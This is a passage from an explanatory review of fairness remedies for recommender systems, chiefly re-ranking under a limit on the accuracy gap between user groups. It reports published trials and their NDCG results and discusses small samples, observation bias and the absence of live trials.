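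If the correction is also the same for every course, it leaves the order of each woman's recommendations unchanged. The average error it corrects may also be very small, because after training the errors on a user's recorded ratings add up to λ times that user's offset. For example, if women have 50 ratings each, an average offset of −0.2 and λ = 5, their average training error is only −0.02. A separate correction for each course would have more effect, but it would be estimated from far fewer ratings.

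Observation bias can make the correction introduce error. In the earlier example, where women who enjoy STEM rarely rate a programming course, the correction would lower a correct average prediction of 3.5 to 2.6.

### Re-ranking under a limit on the gap

Re-ranking changes the recommendation lists and leaves the predicted scores as they are. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation*, start from a long list of items for each person. Their method picks ten items from each list so that the total of the predicted scores is as high as possible, on condition that

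|average accuracy for group 1 − average accuracy for group 2| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest gap the service will accept. Because the condition concerns group averages, the method has to choose everyone's lists together. Li and colleagues use an optimisation program that finds good solutions but not always the best one.

They applied it to purchases of beauty products, groceries and health products on Amazon. The first group is the top 5 per cent of users by number of interactions, total spending or most expensive purchase, and the second is everyone else. The table shows NDCG for matrix factorisation with offsets on the beauty data.

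| Top 5 per cent by | Top group, before | Top group, after | Others, before | Others, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions | 0.6779 | 0.5251 | 0.4100 | 0.4319 |
| Total spending | 0.6594 | 0.4707 | 0.4140 | 0.4355 |
| Most expensive purchase | 0.5359 | 0.4456 | 0.4263 | 0.4337 |

The gap shrank by 65 to 89 per cent, but mostly because the top group's recommendations got worse. When groups were defined by interactions, the top group's score fell by 0.153 and the others' rose by 0.022. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 0.4325 to 0.4397, because the others far outnumber the top group.

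The original method assumes that the re-ranker knows which items are relevant to each person, as Rahmani and Dehghan note in *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022). This may explain the improvement in accuracy, since the re-ranker can then satisfy the limit by moving relevant items into one group's lists or out of the other's. A real service doesn't know which items are relevant when it makes a recommendation.

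The limit is also questionable because it applies to F1, which combines the share of recommended items that are correct with the share of correct items that the list contains. Users in the beauty data have about nine interactions on average, and the test set holds a tenth of the data, so a typical light user has about one hidden item. Even a perfect list of ten then contains nine misses, and its F1 can't exceed 0.18. A list for a heavy user with ten hidden items can score 1. To equalise F1, a perfect recommender would have to give heavy users worse lists than it could.

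The test was also easy because the models ranked each person's hidden purchases against only 100 random products. This is why the NDCG scores are much higher than in most of the other studies.

The disadvantaged group in the trial by Li and colleagues is also not a minority, since it contains 95 per cent of users and, in data like these, most of the interactions. *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* generally leaves out research that compares users by activity, on the grounds that it belongs with the older problem of cold start, which is how to serve users about whom a system knows little. Re-ranking could equally use gender or age groups, but the trial did not use them.

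### The same re-ranker on eight datasets

Rahmani and Dehghan rebuilt the method and tested it with six recommenders on eight datasets, covering films, music, books, shopping, product reviews and visits to places. Their re-ranker estimated relevance from the training data, without access to the correct answers. They divided users in two ways. One separated the most active 5 per cent from everyone else, as before, and the other separated the 20 per cent with the most popular items in their histories.

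Across all 96 combinations, the gap in NDCG fell by 42 per cent on average and overall NDCG rose by 4.4 per cent. The table gives some of the results for weighted matrix factorisation, a version of the model for data on clicks and plays.

| Data | Top group | Top group, before | Top group, after | Others, before | Others, after | Fall in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epinions | Most active 5% | 0.0577 | 0.0417 | 0.0217 | 0.0246 | 53% |
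| Epinions | 20% with most popular items | 0.0392 | 0.0369 | 0.0196 | 0.0207 | 17% |
| Last.fm | Most active 5% | 0.0498 | 0.0383 | 0.0309 | 0.0366 | 91% |
| Last.fm | 20% with most popular items | 0.0453 | 0.0394 | 0.0285 | 0.0319 | 55% |

The re-test supports the claim that re-ranking usually narrows the gap, and again much of the narrowing comes from worse recommendations for the top group. The gain for the others is harder to explain, because the re-ranker starts with lists that already put the model's best guesses first, and moving away from them would normally reduce accuracy. Rahmani and Dehghan attribute the gain to the extra attention the method gives the larger group, but they don't test this separately.

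The size of the effect depended strongly on the dataset and on how the groups were defined. On Epinions, a product review site, changing the definition of the top group cut the improvement from 53 to 17 per cent for the same model. Across the eight datasets, the gap fell most where users had many interactions and least on the two Amazon datasets, where users had the fewest, about 15 on average.

Some of the improvements are too small to mean much. On Last.fm, re-ranking a plain popularity list reduced the gap between the most active users and the rest from 0.0024 to 0.0009, an improvement of 62.5 per cent. The most active group has only 90 people. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, the group's average would have a standard error of about 0.01, so the original gap could easily be chance. With two of the six models, the most active users had lower scores than everyone else,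 and the re-ranker changed nothing.

### Fifteen remedies under one protocol

Rahmani and Dehghan studied a single remedy. In *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Boratto, Fenu and colleagues (2022) set out to compare 15 procedures recently published in leading conferences and journals, including some that change the training objective. They could reproduce only eight, so we can't tell from their comparison whether the published results for the other seven hold up.

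They ran the eight procedures on MovieLens and Last.fm data, evaluated them all in the same way, and compared groups by gender and by age. Some procedures predict ratings and others produce ranked lists. Using the same evaluation avoids a major obstacle to comparing the designers' own trials, which often use similar datasets but prepare, divide and score them differently.

The study distinguishes equity, meaning equally accurate predictions or recommendations across groups, from independence as Kamishima and colleagues define it. Designers rarely score a procedure built for one on the other, though they could.

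Few of the procedures reduced unfairness substantially, and the effect depended on the model, the dataset and the task. A procedure rarely improved fairness under both notions at once, which is unsurprising because the two conflict whenever the groups have different tastes.

The smaller group also did not always get worse recommendations, which fits the audit of children on Last.fm. A remedy that automatically favours the smaller group could therefore widen the gap, for example by giving women more weight in training when their NDCG is already 0.12 and men's is 0.10. A developer needs to measure which group is worse off before choosing a remedy, and to check again afterwards.

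A remedy that does poorly under a common protocol might still work with different tuning. Each remedy adds settings that control how strongly it acts, and those chosen for its designers' data may not suit other data. Boratto and colleagues list this extra tuning among the open problems. But a developer who adopts a published remedy faces the same difficulty, so the common protocol is probably a better guide than the original trial to how the remedy will perform.

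*Practical Perspectives of Consumer Fairness in Recommendation* (Boratto, Fenu and colleagues, 2023), by the same team, criticises trials for often considering only one demographic attribute or not reporting the computing resources required. It assesses existing procedures on eight technical properties, again using two public datasets. This broadens the comparison, but it isn't an independent check on the 2022 findings. The re-test by Rahmani and Dehghan is independent and somewhat more favourable, though it covers only one method and defines groups by behaviour. Like the larger comparison, it finds that the benefit varies widely with the model and the data.

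### Small samples and missing live trials

The datasets in these trials are tiny by commercial standards. After filtering, those of Rahmani and Dehghan have between 943 and 2,677 users, and the most active 5 per cent of MovieLens users number just 47. Even MovieLens 1M, with 1,709 women and 4,331 men, is too small to detect a small gap. If individual NDCG scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the gender gap would have a standard error of about 0.006, so a gap below 0.011 could be due to chance. Comparing the same users before and after a remedy is more precise, if the researchers train the model enough times to average out differences between runs.

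Dividing people into two groups hides differences within each group. Suppose an analyst took the Last.fm audit of children and split its listeners at age 30, with children making up a tenth of the younger group. With matrix factorisation, the younger group's average NDCG would be only 0.0019 above the older group's, although the averages for children and young adults differ by 0.0084. A remedy could close the gap between the two groups without helping the young adults.

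All of these trials used stored data, so they can't show whether people would notice the better recommendations, use a service more, or discover interests that their records don't contain. They also can't show how heavy users would respond to the worse lists that re-ranking gives them.

Remedies that change the output would be the easiest to try on a live service, because the service could keep its existing model and apply the remedy to a random half of users. Re-ranking has an extra difficulty because its limit depends on how accurate each group's recommendations are, which the service can measure only after people respond, and only for the items it showed them. The service would have to set the limit using past responses, which have the same observation bias as the training data, or show some items at random to get a fairer estimate.
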